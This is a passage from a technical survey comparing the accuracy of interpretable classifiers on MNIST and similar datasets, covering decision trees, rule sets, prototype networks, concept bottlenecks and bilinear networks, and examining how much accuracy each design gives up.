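Both trees have the same form, so a soft tree of depth eight can make as few as 324 errors. Training on the labels alone did not produce such a tree, so at least 231 of the extra errors came from difficulty in learning rather than a limit on what the tree could express. Frosst and Hinton attribute the difficulty to the lower nodes, which receive very little of the data. If the 60,000 training images were spread evenly over the 128 nodes on the bottom level, each node would have about 470 images from which to learn 785 parameters.

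The experiment does not explain the other 245 errors. Perhaps no soft tree of this depth can do better, or a better training method or more images might remove some of them. Frosst and Hinton suggest having the network label many new images for the tree to learn from, but they report no test of this on digits. Distillation helped the single-pixel trees of Liu and colleagues much less, closing about 14% of the gap at depth ten. The two studies used different networks and methods, but the contrast suggests that the form of a tree of limited depth reduces its accuracy more when each question concerns only one pixel.

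### Inputs that are not pixels

Soft decision trees also trail neural networks on data whose inputs mean more than pixels, which suggests that pixels are not the whole problem. Frosst and Hinton also tested the Letter data set, which describes capital letters by simple numerical attributes. A soft tree of depth nine was 78.0% accurate when trained on the labels and 81.0% when distilled from a group of neural networks. The group was 95.9% accurate, so the distilled tree was still 14.9 points behind, about six times the gap on MNIST.

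The board game Connect 4 gives a similar result, and shows that a tree can be much less accurate than a neural network even when each input has a clear meaning. Each input records which player, if either, holds one of the 42 squares, and the task is to predict the outcome of the game. Liu and colleagues found that a distilled tree of depth ten was 73.42% accurate and a neural network 86.62%. The outcome depends on how the pieces are arranged together, and a short list of questions about single squares captures little of that.

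### Hyperblocks and the size of a rule set

A rule set lists the conditions for each answer separately, which avoids a decision tree's long chains of questions. In *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*, Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025) used rules that set lower and upper limits on the darkness of certain pixels. If all the pixels in a rule fall within their limits, the rule returns its digit. They call each rule a *hyperblock* because its limits describe a box in a space with one dimension per pixel.

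Their program starts from many small boxes and merges two boxes for the same digit whenever the larger box would contain no training image of another digit. It then deletes limits not needed to keep other digits out, and boxes that account for very few images. On all ten digits, this reduced the number of boxes from 9,984 to 2,534 and the number of limits, which they call clauses, from 7.83 million to about 1.43 million. The final accuracy was 94.4%.

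That figure came from combining the rules with a version of nearest neighbour. The boxes covered only 70.21% of the test images, and nearest neighbour classified the rest by counting how many pixels closely matched those of each training image. Accuracy was 94.8% on the images inside boxes and 93.7% on the others. The combined system was slightly less accurate than the plain nearest-neighbour method of 1998, which classified 95% of the test images correctly without any rules.

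Snyder and colleagues argue that their model is easy to follow because a user can trace any decision to its rule, and they contrast its size with that of a network with 138.4 million parameters. Choosing such a large network makes their model look small. LeNet-1 had only about 2,600 parameters and an error rate of 1.7%, while the hyperblocks contain about 2.86 million numbers and had an error rate of 5.6%.

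Tracing a decision is also harder than it sounds. An average rule has about 560 clauses, such as "this pixel is no darker than 0.3", and a person who read them all might still not know what shape they describe. Reading the whole rule set at one clause per second, eight hours a day, would take about 50 days. The rule set isn't interpretable by the standard that a person can work through the entire model in a reasonable time. It meets only the weaker standard that a person can inspect every step.

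For the easier task of telling 2s from 7s, the same method produced a much smaller model, with an average of 44 boxes and 749 clauses, which a person could read in about 13 minutes. Its accuracy was 98.87% on held-back parts of the training set. The program also simplified this model more thoroughly. The full simplification procedure took too much computing for all ten digits, so Snyder and colleagues used a reduced version that concentrated on the edges of the image. The ten-digit model's 1.43 million clauses are therefore probably more than the method needs.

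### Explaining one prediction or the whole model

One way to measure interpretability is to count clauses. *Implicit Mixtures of Experts for Rigorous Interpretable Machine Learning*, Elazar's thesis at the Australian National University, defines interpretability as inversely proportional to complexity within a suitable class of models. Complexity is the number of nodes in a tree, or the number of experts in a *mixture of experts*, which sends each input to one of several simple models.

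Elazar and Taylor (2022), in *Implicit Mixture of Interpretable Experts for Global and Local Interpretability*, varied that number on MNIST. Each expert was a linear classifier like the one from 1998. A neural network called the *router* chose an expert for each image.

The simplest version of this went wrong in an instructive way. The router learned to recognise the digits itself, and each expert returned the same digit for every image it received. The model had linear experts that anyone could inspect, but they did none of the work. Elazar and Taylor therefore gave each expert a linear routing function of its own and trained the neural router to agree with it. After that, experts specialised in variants of the digits, such as those slanting to the left. The researchers could also discard the neural router and use the linear functions, which gives a model with no black box in it. The accuracies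 were:

| Experts | With the neural router | With linear routing only |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.63% | 96.46% |
| 256 | 98.10% | 98.32% |
| 4,096 | 98.44% | 98.48% |
| 65,536 | 98.76% | 98.82% |
| Unlimited | 99.41% | Not possible |

A person can look through all 16 experts, since there are only 176 pictures of weights, one for each of the ten digits and one for the routing function in each expert. With 65,536 experts there are more than 700,000 pictures, and the model is still about 0.6 points less accurate than the unlimited version. On these figures, a model that someone can inspect as a whole loses about 3 points of accuracy. Part of that loss comes from the training method. When Elazar and Taylor trained 16 linear experts directly, without a neural network to generate them, accuracy was 97.56%, which reduces the loss to less than 2 points. Direct training was less accurate than using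 a neural network to generate the experts when there were 256 or more, and it overfitted with the largest mixtures.

With unlimited experts, a neural network in effect produces a new linear classifier for each image. The user can see that classifier and learn, for instance, that an 8 would have counted as a 3 without the left-hand sides of its loops. Accuracy barely drops, and Elazar and Taylor conclude that their framework implies no trade-off between accuracy and the ability to explain single predictions. But the explanation doesn't cover why the network produced that particular classifier. *Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is stricter about mixtures. It requires the part that assigns inputs to experts to be interpretable too and rules out neural networks for that job, so the unlimited version would not qualify.

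Another of Elazar's models explains single predictions by dividing the evidence among the pixels. Elazar (2022), in *Conditional Autoregressors are Interpretable Classifiers*, trained a network to predict each pixel from the earlier ones, reading from left to right and top to bottom, given which digit the image shows. To classify an image, the program assumes each of the ten digits in turn, multiplies the probabilities of all the pixels, and picks the digit with the largest product. The evidence that pixel *i* supplies for digit *y* is

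log *P*(*x*ᵢ | earlier pixels, *y*) − log *P*(*x*ᵢ | earlier pixels)

which is positive when knowing the digit makes the pixel less surprising. These amounts add up exactly to the total evidence for the digit, so the heat map of them does not approximate the model in the way that a post hoc explanation may. The network that computes each probability remains opaque.

This model's accuracy was 95.45%, compared with 99.45% for a standard network. Elazar then trained a second version that reached 99.44% and concluded that the method does not lack expressive power. But that version's training data included the 10,000 test images, with labels predicted by the standard network, so its score shows only that the model can store the right answers for those images, not how well it would do on new ones. The fair figure for Elazar's model on its own is therefore the first one, a gap of 4 points. Frosst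 and Hinton also used a network's predictions, but they described their gain as better generalisation to test cases.

These results do not necessarily hold for harder images. According to Elazar's thesis, two improved kinds of small mixture matched the accuracy of black-box models on MNIST, but were still less accurate than those models on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

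### Tsetlin machines

Much more accurate rule-based classifiers now exist. One is the *Tsetlin machine*, which first classifies every pixel as dark or light. It then learns clauses such as "pixel 210 is dark and pixel 455 is light and pixel 460 is dark". Each clause has a counter for every possible condition. The counter determines whether the clause includes that condition, and training raises or lowers it through rewards and penalties. Each clause that matches the image votes for or against a digit, and the machine predicts the digit with the highest total.

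A Tsetlin machine can be perfectly readable. In an example from *torchtsetlin* (Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo, 2026), the machine has 12 yes/no inputs and 20 clauses for each of two classes, and the correct answer depends on whether exactly one of two particular inputs is "yes". Although 40% of the training labels were wrong, the machine recovered the rule and printed it in one line per case.

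Classifying digits takes far more clauses. In tests of several software libraries, Thambawita and colleagues measured about 98% accuracy on MNIST with 2,000 clauses per digit. A convolutional version, whose clauses each describe a 10-by-10-pixel patch that can match at different positions, reached about 99.1%, equal to LeNet-5 and only about 0.3 points below the standard network that Elazar used. On this evidence, using logical rules to classify digits reduces accuracy very little.

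However, the machine has 20,000 clauses and decides by adding up their votes. Increasing the number of clauses per digit from 1,000 to 64,000 barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 99.02% and 99.29% in the best training settings. The smallest of these machines is therefore nearly as accurate as the others, but even it has 10,000 clauses.

In *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025) reduced the total to 2,500 clauses by letting all ten digits share them, and obtained 98.5% accuracy. They acknowledge that a single clause cannot explain a prediction, because clauses work in combination. They therefore superimpose all the matching clauses on the image and show the user a coloured picture. This picture is much like a heat map, although its contents come from the model's own rules. Their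 pictures of a whole class are only approximate, since one clause may match in several places. On photographs of faces, the method needed 25,000 clauses and was 86.50% accurate at recognising seven attributes such as smiling, while a standard deep network was 88.82% accurate.

### Logic-gate networks

A *logic-gate network* computes its answer with the simplest operations in a computer. Each gate takes two yes/no inputs and applies one of 16 rules to them, such as "both" or "the first but not the second". The gates in the last layer form ten groups, one per digit, and the network predicts the digit whose group has the most gates switched on.

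Researchers developed these networks for fast, low-power chips, not for human readers, but the smallest ones are surprisingly simple to describe. With a single layer, the model is just a list of two-pixel tests for each digit, and it chooses the digit that passes the most tests. Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, report the following results for one layer:

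| Gates in total | Tests per digit | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 95.6% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 97.0% |
| 4,000 | 400 | 97.9% |
| 8,000 | 800 | 98.3% |

These are the highest test accuracies reached during training, so they are slightly optimistic. With other training settings, 8,000 gates reached 98.45%, and two layers of 8,000 reached 98.92%. Even so, 100 two-pixel tests per digit were more accurate than the hyperblocks with 1.43 million clauses. A person could read all 1,000 tests in less than 20 minutes but might not learn much from them, because each test provides very little evidence and the prediction depends on how many pass.

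The size of a rule set also depends on the training method. Earlier logic-gate networks connected their gates at random and needed 384,000 gates to reach 98.47% accuracy. Mommen and colleagues trained the connections as well, and reached nearly the same accuracy with about 8,000 gates. The earlier networks were large more because their gates were poorly connected than because the task required that many rules. Better search methods may also shrink other large rule sets, including the hyperblocks.

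Deeper networks of logic gates are harder to read. Brändle, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *From MNIST to ImageNet*, used six layers of 64,000 gates each, so each gate in the last layer could depend on up to 64 pixels. On 11 classes taken from MNIST and similar collections, their best setting was 97.40% accurate, compared with 96.20% for an ordinary neural network. Using logic gates did not reduce accuracy in that test, but nobody could follow all 384,000 gates, even though each one is easy to understand.

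### Small trees on learned features

A decision tree can be tiny if it splits on features more useful than pixels. In *Exploring Layerwise Decision Making in DNNs*, Mouton and Davel (2022) trained neural networks with ten hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. They recorded which units were on or off for each image, then built a separate decision tree for each layer using only these values.

| Layer that supplies the inputs | Questions in the tree | Test accuracy |
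|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,682 | 89.60% |
| 2 | 1,341 | 95.67% |
| 3 | 184 | 97.47% |
| 4 | 33 | 97.77% |
| 10 | 9 | 97.81% |

The last tree has nine questions, the fewest possible for a tree with ten answers, and is about as accurate as the network itself. But its questions have the form "Is unit 66 on?", and answering them takes ten layers of arithmetic that nobody can follow. Mouton and Davel interpret each unit by averaging the images that switch it on. The average for unit 66 is clearly a 0, but several other units respond to a mixture of digits.

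The tree is short because, by the network's last layer, most training images of the same digit produce one of a few on/off patterns. Prototype networks similarly use a neural network to compute the features and restrict only the steps that follow.

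## Digit networks tested with and without an interpretable part

In an *ablation comparison*, researchers build a network with an interpretable part, remove or replace that part, retrain the network in the same way, and compare the two accuracies. If nothing else has changed, the difference in accuracy is the effect of that part. This avoids the main weakness of comparing different model families, which is that the two models differ in many ways at once.

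An ablation comparison does not measure how much the interpretable part explains. An interpretable layer at the end of a large network may restrict it very little, in which case accuracy will drop very little too. Mouton and Davel's nine-question tree matched its network's accuracy because the ten layers below it had already sorted the digits. Rudin warned about manufactured trade-offs, but researchers can also manufacture a tie by adding an interpretable part that leaves the difficult part of the classification to the rest of the network.

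### A network with 15 prototypes

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, including Rudin, 2017) tests a *prototype network* on MNIST with and without its interpretable part. A prototype network classifies an image by its distance to typical examples it has learned.

The distances come from an *autoencoder*, which pairs an encoder network that learns to compress an image with a decoder network that learns to restore it. The encoder passes the 784 pixels through four convolutional layers and produces a code of 40 numbers. Comparing codes works better than comparing pixels, since a 7 shifted slightly to the right can differ from the original in many pixels.

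Each of the 15 prototypes is also a list of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn it into an image. For a new image, the network calculates the squared distance between the image's code and each prototype. A table of 150 learned weights, one for each prototype-digit pair, converts the 15 distances into ten scores. A standard function, softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Training minimises a loss with four terms:

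loss = *E* + λ*R* + λ₁*R*₁ + λ₂*R*₂

In the formulas below, *f* is the encoder, *g* is the decoder, **x**ᵢ is one of *n* training images and **p**ⱼ is one of *m* prototypes.

| Term | Formula | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| *E* | −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log(probability of the correct digit for **x**ᵢ) | Wrong or hesitant predictions |
| *R* | (1/*n*) Σᵢ ‖*g*(*f*(**x**ᵢ)) − **x**ᵢ‖² | Images that the decoder restores badly |
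| *R*₁ | (1/*m*) Σⱼ minᵢ ‖**p**ⱼ − *f*(**x**ᵢ)‖² | Prototypes far from every training image |
| *R*₂ | (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ ‖*f*(**x**ᵢ) − **p**ⱼ‖² | Training images far from every prototype |

Li and colleagues set all three λs to 0.05. *E* is the usual classification loss, and the other terms are meant to make the prototypes readable. When Li and colleagues removed *R*₁ from a similar network for pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real cars. Without *R*₂, some prototypes were nearly duplicates and the set did not represent all the images.

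The digit network was trained on 55,000 images, which were randomly distorted on each of 1,500 passes through the data. The decoded prototypes mostly look like real handwriting. Three resemble a 6, three a 2 and two a 3, and each of the other digits has one. The three 6s differ in their angle and in where the loop closes.

### One 6, from pixels to prediction

Li and colleagues trace one test image of a 6 through the network. The encoder reduces it to 40 numbers, and the prototype layer measures its distance from all 15 prototypes. The three 6s are the closest prototypes, and one of them is much closer than the other two.

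The network then classifies the image by elimination. Nearly every prototype has a large negative weight on the digit it resembles, so an image far from the prototype gets a much lower score for that digit. The weight is −25.66 between the 0 prototype and the digit 0, and −11.20 between one of the 6 prototypes and the digit 6. If the image's squared distance is 1.5 from the 0 prototype and 0.2 from that 6 prototype, the score for 0 drops by 38.5 and the score for 6 by only 2.2. The scores for most other digits drop sharply in the same way. In the real example, the network gave 6 a probability of 99.99%.

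A person can look at all 15 pictures, the 15 distances and the 150 weights in a few minutes. This makes the last steps of the network much easier to follow than the rule sets with thousands or millions of clauses, and the network is more accurate than nearly all of them.

### What the prototypes cost

Li and colleagues trained two reduced networks for comparison. One replaces the prototype layer with an ordinary layer with 15 outputs. The other also removes the decoder and changes the activation function, which makes it a plain convolutional network about as complex as LeNet-5.

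| Network | Test accuracy | Errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| With prototypes | 99.22% | 78 |
| Ordinary layer instead of prototypes | 99.24% | 76 |
| Plain convolutional network | 99.23% | 77 |

The largest gap is two images, which is well within the margin of error for an accuracy of 99.22%. Replacing only the prototype layer isolates its effect better than using the plain network, which differs in three ways. Li and colleagues conclude that their design does not reduce accuracy, "at least not in this case".

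Li and colleagues also tested a prototype network that identifies the angle of a car in a computer-generated picture, choosing among 11 angles. It was 93.5% accurate, compared with 94.2% for a network with no decoder and an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. The test set has only 154 images, so the gap of 0.7 points amounts to one picture. On the training images, the gap was larger, 98.2% against 99.8%. One would expect a smaller gap on new images than on training images if the restriction reduced estimation error. Li and colleagues also noticed that *R*₁ and *R*₂ seemed to limit overfitting, but left measuring this effect for later work.

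On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, their prototype network was 89.95% accurate, but they didn't train a version without the prototypes for comparison. They cite ordinary networks of similar complexity that scored between 87.6% and 92.5%, so the prototypes might have lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points, raised it by about as much, or made no difference.

A later comparison on MNIST used many more training runs. In *Learning local discrete features in explainable-by-design convolutional neural networks*, Kaplanoglou and Diamantaras (2024) added a layer that strengthens the most active units at each position in the image. The ranking of the units then describes the patch at that position. They trained networks of 12 sizes with and without the layer, ten times each. The average error was lower with the layer for six sizes, higher for five and equal for one, and the gap was never much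 more than 0.05 percentage points. The most accurate pair had error rates of 0.256% with the layer and 0.263% without it.

This is better evidence of a negligible loss of accuracy than one figure per network, but the interpretable part explains less than the prototypes do. The network that makes the prediction is still opaque, and a separate probabilistic model, fitted afterwards, provides the explanation. This second model agreed with the network on 99.62% of images when it used patterns from the network's last level, but it predicted the digits no better than chance when it used patterns from the first. The explanation therefore works well only at the last level, when the network has nearly finished classifying the digit.

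### The encoder is still a black box

The same objection applies to the prototype network. A user can see that an image's code is close to a certain 6, but not why the encoder put it there. The encoder is a four-layer convolutional network, as opaque as the networks it replaces. The ablation comparison kept the encoder in place, so it shows that replacing the last steps of a network with readable ones loses almost no accuracy. How much accuracy a fully readable digit network would lose remains untested there. Li and colleagues say only that their model lets a user "partially trace the path of classification".

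The objection matters most when the encoder's measure of similarity differs from a person's judgment. The prototype network's successor, ProtoPNet, compares patches of a photograph with learned patches, such as a bird's wing or head. *This Looks Like That* (2018), which introduced ProtoPNet, acknowledges "some accuracy gap" between the network and the best models. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed that specially designed noise, or the faint blemishes left by JPEG compression, could distort ProtoPNet's comparisons. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of this family of models, describes the problem as unsolved and reproduces a case in which a related network gave a bird similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 with prototypes that may look unlike it to a person.

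In such cases, "this looks like that" accurately describes the distances the network computed, but it misleads readers who assume "looks like" means what it would mean to a person.

### A picture of a 0 that counts as "not 0"

Even a clear prototype may not represent the digit it shows. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) extended Li's design to four layers of prototypes and reached 98.05% accuracy on MNIST. Prototypes in the first layer looked like digits, but those in the third and fourth layers were almost indistinguishable shapes.

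The researchers then copied the deepest prototypes into a network with one prototype layer and froze them, so that training could change only the autoencoder and the weights. Accuracy stayed about the same. Using random points as the frozen prototypes also gave similar accuracy and sharply drawn digits. García-Cuesta and colleagues attribute the sharpness to the autoencoder and the layout of its codes, not to the prototypes' own values. This is plausible because *R*₁ and *R*₂ penalize distance between codes and prototypes. If the prototypes cannot move, training can move the codes towards them instead, and the decoder then learns to draw digits from the random points.

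Their most striking example is a simpler network that separates 0s from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. One of its four prototypes is clearly a 0, but when they converted that prototype's weights into shares of a vote, 66% went to "other". Closeness to this prototype therefore counted as mild evidence that an image was *not* a 0. The 12 test images closest to it were all ordinary 0s, and the network classified them all correctly, so the other prototypes must have outweighed it. A user who saw only the pictures of the prototypes would have misunderstood how the network reached its answers.

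Li and colleagues explained a milder case in 2017. One of their three 2-like prototypes has its strongest weight on 7 (−4.82), followed by 8 (−4.14) and 2 (−2.69). They suggest that the digits share the prototype because it looks like a 7 if you cover its tail and like an 8 if you join two of its ends. This explanation is reasonable for their network, whose full table of weights is short enough to read beside the pictures, but it does not explain why an ordinary 0 should count towards "other".

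Li and colleagues describe a simpler version that could fix this, though they did not use it for digits. It has one prototype per class and fixed weights, so an image always gets the class of its nearest prototype. García-Cuesta and colleagues suggest constraining training so that a prototype's appearance must match its role, or checking for contradictions afterward. Any of these would connect the pictures to the labels more reliably, but the encoder would still be opaque.

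### Concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* uses named properties in place of pictures. A neural network first predicts a set of concepts, such as "has a loop at the top", and a second step predicts the label from those concepts alone. Batra (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, works through an example on MNIST with ten yes/no concepts. The second step is a linear layer, so a person can read how much each concept counts for each digit. Here are four of the ten definitions:

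| Digit | Concepts that apply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Top loop, bottom loop |
| 7 | Vertical stroke, top horizontal, bottom horizontal, diagonal stroke |
| 8 | Top loop, bottom loop, narrow waist |
| 9 | Top loop, narrow waist |

Every digit needs a different combination of concepts. Without "narrow waist", 0 and 8 would have the same combination, so the second step could not distinguish them even if the network predicted every concept correctly.

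Batra trained the models on 20,000 images and tested them on 4,000. A black box with the same convolutional layers was 98.2% accurate. The bottleneck model was 98.1% accurate when it learned concepts and digits together, and 98.0% when it learned the concepts first, so it misclassified about four and eight more test images than the black box, respectively.

The bottleneck barely restricts this model, however, because Batra assigned the same concepts to every image of a digit. Every 7 in the data has the concept "bottom horizontal", although hardly anyone writes a 7 with a stroke along the bottom. If the network had relied on detecting that stroke, it would have got this concept wrong for nearly every 7. About a tenth of the images are 7s and each image has ten concepts, so these errors would have lowered concept accuracy by about 1 point. But concept accuracy was 99.2%, only 0.8 points below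 perfect. So at least some of the time, the network must have recognised the 7 as a whole and then produced the concepts assigned to 7s.

The same problem affects a test that makes the model look as if people can correct its mistakes. When a person replaces the predicted concepts with the right ones, accuracy rises to 100%. But each combination of concepts belongs to exactly one digit, so supplying the right concepts amounts to supplying the answer.

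### How information leaks through concept scores

A bottleneck model usually passes on a score between 0 and 1 for each concept, and the exact score can carry more information than a yes or no. A network might give "vertical stroke" a score of 0.95 for a 1 and 0.75 for a 7. Both scores mean "yes", but the second step can use the difference to tell the digits apart. Researchers call this *leakage*. Batra notes that it can happen when a model learns concepts and digits together, because training then favors scores that contain extra information useful for identifying the digit.

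A master's thesis, *Emerging Evolutionary Concepts* (ALHachem, 2025), appears to contain an extreme case. ALHachem used image-processing software to measure five concepts in each MNIST image: loops, curves, and vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines. The bottleneck model labelled 97.8% of digits correctly, although its accuracy on the concepts was 48.6%. A random forest given only the original yes/no concepts labelled 31.4% of digits correctly. The bottleneck model's concept scores most likely contained information about the digit that had little to do with the concepts they were named after.

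ALHachem then divided the four usable concepts (the curve detector had failed) into 30 narrower ones by grouping the network's internal values. Accuracy rose to 64.3%, still 33.5 points below the bottleneck model. The detectors were crude, and better ones would probably narrow that gap, so it is not a good estimate of the accuracy lost when concepts contain only the information their names describe. But the result does show how much a bottleneck's accuracy can depend on other information.

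Rounding each score to yes or no before the second step prevents this leakage. A model with suitable concepts may lose little accuracy, but one that relied on leakage will lose a lot.

### Measuring a side channel

If the named concepts leave out something the task needs, a designer can add a *side channel*, a set of unnamed numbers that bypass the concepts. Batra's version uses 16 numbers. Its accuracy was 98.3%, slightly above the black box's, but correcting all its concepts raised that only to 98.4%. The model without a side channel reached 100% in the same test, so the side-channel model's predictions must have relied heavily on the 16 unnamed numbers.

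Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure this dependence directly. They run the model normally, then again with the side channel fixed at a value that does not depend on the image. Their score is

independence = share of inputs for which the two predictions agree

A score of 100% means the side channel never changes the answer. They also add a penalty to the training loss whenever the two runs disagree. They train many models with different penalties to plot accuracy against independence for each design. They round the concepts to yes or no throughout, which prevents leakage.

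Their digit task is MNIST-Addition, in which a model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts identify the digit in each image, so they contain everything the task needs. Even so, models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on the side channel. With the penalty, models that used a neural network for the second step reached high accuracy without relying on it. Training for accuracy alone had therefore made these models less interpretable for no benefit.

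By contrast, models whose second step was a linear layer were either accurate and entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. A linear layer cannot identify every sum correctly on its own. For each possible sum, it adds one weight for the first digit and one for the second, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. For the sum 9, the totals for (0, 9) and (9, 0) must be above the threshold, while those for (0, 0) and (9, 9) must be below it. But both sets of pairs use the same four weights, so the two totals in each set add up to the same number, and no choice of weights can meet all four requirements.

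A linear layer can add two digits if the model picks the sum with the highest score instead of making a separate yes-or-no decision for each sum. The layer can give each possible sum *s* the score 2*s* × (first digit + second digit) − *s*². For a 3 and a 5, the sum 8 scores 64, while 7 and 9 each score 63. The large loss of accuracy therefore came from how the model used the layer's outputs, not from the restriction to weighted sums.

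A model that learns logical rules also did badly at first, even though rules can express single-digit addition. When Debot and Marra gave it rules taken from a decision tree, it became nearly perfect on both accuracy and independence. Its initial poor performance, like some of the losses from decision trees, came from failing to find a good readable model when one existed.

On CelebA, a collection of 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, the named concepts do not contain everything the task needs. The most accurate model with a linear layer was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% with it. With the penalty, the largest weights for predicting whether someone is young shifted from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair.

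The independence score covers only the step from concepts to label. In MNIST-Addition, the concepts are the digits, which a convolutional network still has to recognize. The interpretable part only adds two numbers, so the experiment provides little evidence of how making digit *recognition* interpretable would affect accuracy.

### Bilinear networks

Some researchers have tried to remove the opaque encoder altogether by changing the arithmetic in the network's layers. An ordinary layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Which sums become zero depends on the image, so the weights alone do not show how the inputs combine. A *bilinear layer* has no activation function. It computes two sets of weighted sums and multiplies them in pairs:

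*g*(**x**) = (*W***x**) ⊙ (*V***x**)

Here **x** is the input, *W* and *V* are tables of weights, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. In a network with one such layer, a digit's score is a sum over pairs of inputs, each pair having a fixed weight. Nobody could read hundreds of thousands of pair weights, but a standard operation called eigendecomposition rewrites the sum exactly as

score = λ₁(**v**₁ · **x**)² + λ₂(**v**₂ · **x**)² + …

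Each **v** is a pattern that a person can view as a picture, and its λ measures how strongly the pattern counts for or against the digit. The calculation uses only the weights, not input images. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied it to MNIST and to small language models in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive patterns detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions. The next two detect the lower part. One of the negative patterns detects an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have its horizontal stroke.

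The patterns can also reveal mistakes in what a network has learned. In networks trained without added noise, Pearce and colleagues found large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where handwriting rarely reaches. They used these weights to design a faint mask for pixels that are active in fewer than 1% of images. Adding the mask made the network misread digits more often than adding a scrambled version did. A heat map for a single prediction could easily fail to show this weakness, because almost no normal image has ink on those pixels.

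*Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reports 98.05% accuracy on MNIST, or 98.34% with noise added during training. Keeping only the ten strongest patterns for each digit lowered accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. The reduced model consists of 100 pictures and their strengths, few enough for a person to look through them all. Elazar and Taylor's 16-expert mixture needed more pictures to reach similar or lower accuracy.

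Reading the pictures one at a time can still mislead. Because each match is squared, a pattern responds equally to an image and to its opposite. One of the patterns for the digit 1 also combines 1s with different slants. The strongest positive pattern for 1 responds most to 4s. Pearce and colleagues expect a negative pattern, which detects horizontal lines in the middle of the image, to cancel that response. The 0 prototype had a similar problem, but this decomposition is exact and covers the whole network, so a reader can find the cancelling pattern.

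Measuring how much accuracy a bilinear layer loses requires a comparison with an ordinary network trained in the same way, which these figures do not provide. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, using SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. Their networks stack several bilinear layers, and they analyse them as a *tensor network*, which represents one enormous table of weights as many small ones joined together. A linear model is only 23% accurate on these images.

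| Layers | Bilinear network | Ordinary ReLU network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% | 1.9 points |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% | 1.5 points |

The bilinear network was less accurate at every depth, although the paper's abstract describes the result as "equal accuracy". Longer training might widen the gap, since Dooms and colleagues found that it helps ReLU networks but sometimes does not help bilinear ones. Neither kind of network here is convolutional, so the accuracy gap between the bilinear network and a convolutional network like LeNet-5 could be larger.

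Giving up those 2 points or so makes the whole network open to analysis. In the three-layer version, Dooms and colleagues could discard about 70% of the internal dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. The first two layers mostly added patterns together, so the researchers could trace each digit's main pattern back to a recognisable picture of that digit. This may not work for much deeper networks. Each extra layer doubles the number of inputs the network can multiply together, from two with one layer to eight with three, and Dooms and colleagues expect the interactions in deeper models to be harder to interpret.

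## Recognisers built from separate parts

Bilinear networks make a recogniser's arithmetic easier to analyse without dividing the recogniser into parts. An engineer can instead build a recogniser from separate parts, so that people can inspect, test or replace each one on its own. A *decomposed model* is built from such parts or divided into them after training.

An engineer can split a trained network into parts, but the parts together may no longer give the same answers. The engineer can instead train a network so that its units form separate groups, but those groups may not match anything a person would recognise. A third option is to choose the parts beforehand, such as a detector for petals. Each part then has a clear purpose, but the chosen parts may leave out information that the task needs. In all these designs the parts are usually small neural networks, so each part may still be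 a black box.

### One module for each digit

In *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2020) split each network trained to recognise digits into ten modules, one per digit. The idea came from software engineering, where a programmer can reuse or replace one piece of a program without rewriting the others. Each module receives the whole image and determines only whether it shows that module's digit.

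To make the module for 0, a program runs up to 1,000 training images of 0s through the network. When a hidden unit stays inactive for one of these images, the program deletes most of that unit's connections. It stops once fewer than a tenth of the connections into the output layer remain. The resulting module outputs "0" for every image, so the program runs a few images of other digits through it and restores the connections that those images use. Finally, it merges the nine other outputs into a single "not 0" output.

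All ten modules process each image in parallel. If exactly one outputs "yes", its digit is the answer. Otherwise, the answer is the digit whose module gives the highest probability.

The choice of which connections to restore matters a great deal. Pan and Rajan tried four rules, and with one of them the modules from all four MNIST networks labelled less than 10% of digits correctly, no better than guessing. These are the results with the best rule, for networks with 49 units in each hidden layer:

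| Hidden layers | Whole network | Ten modules | Extra errors in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.91% | 94.90% | 1 |
| 2 | 98.39% | 96.82% | 157 |
| 3 | 98.47% | 96.33% | 214 |
| 4 | 96.79% | 96.75% | 4 |

Pan and Rajan report an average loss of only 0.01 percentage points across 16 networks, including ones for letters, clothing and Japanese characters, but two digit networks became clearly less accurate. The most accurate digit network made 153 errors before it was divided into modules and 367 after. In the average, these losses are almost entirely offset by one letter network, whose accuracy rose from 91.88% to 95.33%. That gain looks odd, because the modules had scored 91.89% until a last tidying step. Without that network, the average loss is 0.24 points. On MNIST alone it is 0.94 points.

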